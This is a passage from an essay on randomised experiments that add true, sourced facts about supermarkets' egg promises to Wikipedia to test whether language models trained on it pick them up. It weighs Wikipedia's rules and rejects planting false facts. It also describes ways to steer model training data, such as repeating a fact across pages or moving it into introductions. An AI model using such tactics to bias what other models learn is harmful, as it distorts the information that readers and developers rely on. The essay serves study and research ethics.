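An editor who sees the egg promise on one chain's page may copy it to the parent company's page, add it to a list of cage-free commitments, or look up a rival's promise and add that too. If the rival is on the waiting list, its promise has then been added early, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers can reduce this problem by treating all the pages of one corporate group as a single unit in the draw. They should also search Wikipedia regularly for facts still on the waiting list.

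Some additions won't last. Editors of the Dutch Wikipedia removed most of the Hinnosaar team's text soon after it appeared. It would be tempting to drop such pages from the analysis, but editors don't revert at random. If they mostly remove additions about well-defended pages of famous chains, dropping these leaves a first group with fewer famous chains than the waiting list. Researchers should therefore compare the groups as the coin assigned them, whatever happened to the edits afterwards. They can then estimate the effect of an addition that is actually on the page:

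effect of a surviving addition = difference between the groups ÷ (share present in the first group − share present in the waiting group)

Suppose the groups differ by 6 points, 75 per cent of the first group's additions survived, and other editors had independently added 10 per cent of the waiting facts. The estimate is then 6 ÷ (0.75 − 0.10), or about 9 points. This assumes that an addition has no effect once it is removed, which is only roughly true, because a dump may have been made while the addition was live.

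The largest practical drawback is the long wait. If volunteers made the first additions in January 2027 and the others in January 2028, the most informative models would be those trained on text collected up to late 2027, and many of these would not be released until 2028. By then a supermarket may have kept its promise or dropped it. Researchers may need to question several generations of models before one clearly reflects the additions, and a later generation might learn less from Wikipedia than an earlier one if its developer changes the training mixture.

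The delay also affects readers, who go without useful material for a year when an article is on the waiting list. This is easy to defend if volunteers couldn't have written everything at once anyway. But it would be wrong to delay an urgent correction, such as removing a false accusation against a living person, so the lottery should exclude such edits.

### What Wikipedia's rules allow

Wikipedia's editors decide whether an addition stays, even if its timing is chosen at random. Their central policy, *Neutral point of view*, requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence. Editors call this due weight, and it applies to aspects of a subject as well as to opinions. A newspaper citation supports the claim that a chain made a promise about eggs, but whether the promise deserves a paragraph depends on how much attention independent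 sources on the chain give it. A campaign that adds the same paragraph to a hundred articles has to judge each case separately, because the paragraph may be justified for a company that sells mostly eggs but not for one that sells mostly furniture.

Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline strongly discourages people from directly editing articles about their employers, clients, relatives or themselves. They should instead disclose the connection and propose changes on the article's discussion page. People who edit for pay must disclose who pays them. Caring about hens doesn't in itself create a conflict of interest, but working for the organisation whose criticism appears in the paragraph probably does.

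Exame's *Deputados tentam tirar dados negativos de próprios verbetes na Wikipédia* reports what happened when Brazilian deputies and their staff ignored this advice in the months before the 2022 election. One evening, someone tried nine times in 18 minutes to change the article on Luis Miranda. Editors reverted the changes within five minutes and restricted the page to experienced users. An account with the same name as an aide to Bia Kicis changed her description from "far right" to "right", saying that Kicis had asked for the change. Editors reverted this too. Even if such edits were allowed, they would be poorly suited to an experiment, since editors would revert most of them.

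People may coordinate their work on Wikipedia, and its WikiProjects bring editors together to improve articles on a theme, such as railways or women scientists. But editors may not recruit allies to sway a discussion, or notify only those who are likely to agree with them. The researchers in a lottery would be unusually tempted to do so, because every revert weakens their experiment. They should agree beforehand not to restore an addition that another editor has removed, and to argue for it only as they would for any other edit.

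The "not a laboratory" section of Wikipedia's policy *What Wikipedia is not* forbids research projects that disrupt the community or harm articles, even temporarily. Researchers are told to discuss potentially controversial projects with editors first, and are advised to disclose their institutions and intentions. A lottery of good additions can meet these conditions, but editors would still spend unpaid time checking 210 new paragraphs. The team should therefore spread the additions over several weeks and offer to help with corrections.

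Being open about the experiment can affect its results, because editors who know about it might examine its additions more strictly than other edits or start adding facts from the waiting list. Researchers can measure both effects by tracking what is on each page, so this isn't a good reason to keep the experiment secret.

### Why not plant a false fact?

A false statement would make the cleanest test. If a volunteer wrote on Wikipedia that a supermarket's founder had once kept 300 peacocks, and a model later repeated it, the model could not have learned it from a newspaper. For the same reason, the experiments with private training runs used invented people, and Germain invented a contest.

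On Wikipedia, such an edit would deceive readers and waste the time of the editors who have to find it. It would break the rule against harming articles even if the researcher planned to remove it after a week. The researcher couldn't undo it completely, because a dump, a copy on another website or a trained model might preserve the claim about peacocks for years. Carlini and colleagues made no edits for their study of vandalism in dumps, and they notified Wikipedia of the weakness they had found.

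Researchers can run much the same test with facts that are true but obscure. A detail from a company's printed history or a local archive may not appear in any searchable corpus. If researchers add it to the article and it appears in a model's output only afterward, Wikipedia is a likely source. The edit also improves the article, provided the detail is worth including. It must still meet the standard of due weight, which excludes most trivia, so researchers would find fewer such facts than they could invent.

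### Is it acceptable to edit with AI in mind?

If every addition is accurate, neutral in tone and well sourced, and the volunteers openly say they hope to influence chatbots, defenders of the campaign can point out that Wikipedia editors judge text by its sources and balance. They can't reliably judge motives, since most contributors use pseudonyms, and many write about a subject because they want more people to know about it. Readers still benefit from a paragraph that was written to influence a model. Companies already write websites for chatbots to find. If independent volunteers stay out, a chatbot may answer a shopper's question about eggs using the supermarket's own publicity.

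The main objection is that individually good edits can have a bad combined effect. An editor who reviews one paragraph sees only that supermarket's article. Nobody reviews the decision to add paragraphs about eggs to a hundred articles and leave out wages, food waste or prices, although that selection is most likely to influence a model's general picture of the industry. An egg producers' association could do the same with accurate, sourced paragraphs on hen deaths in cage-free barns, and the balance of articles might then depend on which side had more volunteers. Wikipedia's due weight policy is supposed to prevent this by making articles follow the sources, but editors have to apply it, and organised groups are more likely to join the discussion.

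Writing for models may also make articles worse for people, even if every sentence is true. A volunteer who learns that some developers train only on introductions has a reason to move facts about eggs into the introduction, and one who learns that repetition helps has a reason to put the same fact on five pages.

The defenders are right that hoping to influence a model doesn't make a good edit bad. A volunteer can check an edit by asking whether it would still be worth making if no developer trained on Wikipedia. The paragraph on the promise and the slow progress could pass this check, but moving it to the introduction only to influence a model would fail. The check doesn't cover a campaign's choice of theme across a hundred articles. For that, the campaign would have to list its pages and purpose publicly on Wikipedia, so that editors who don't share its aims can review all the edits together.
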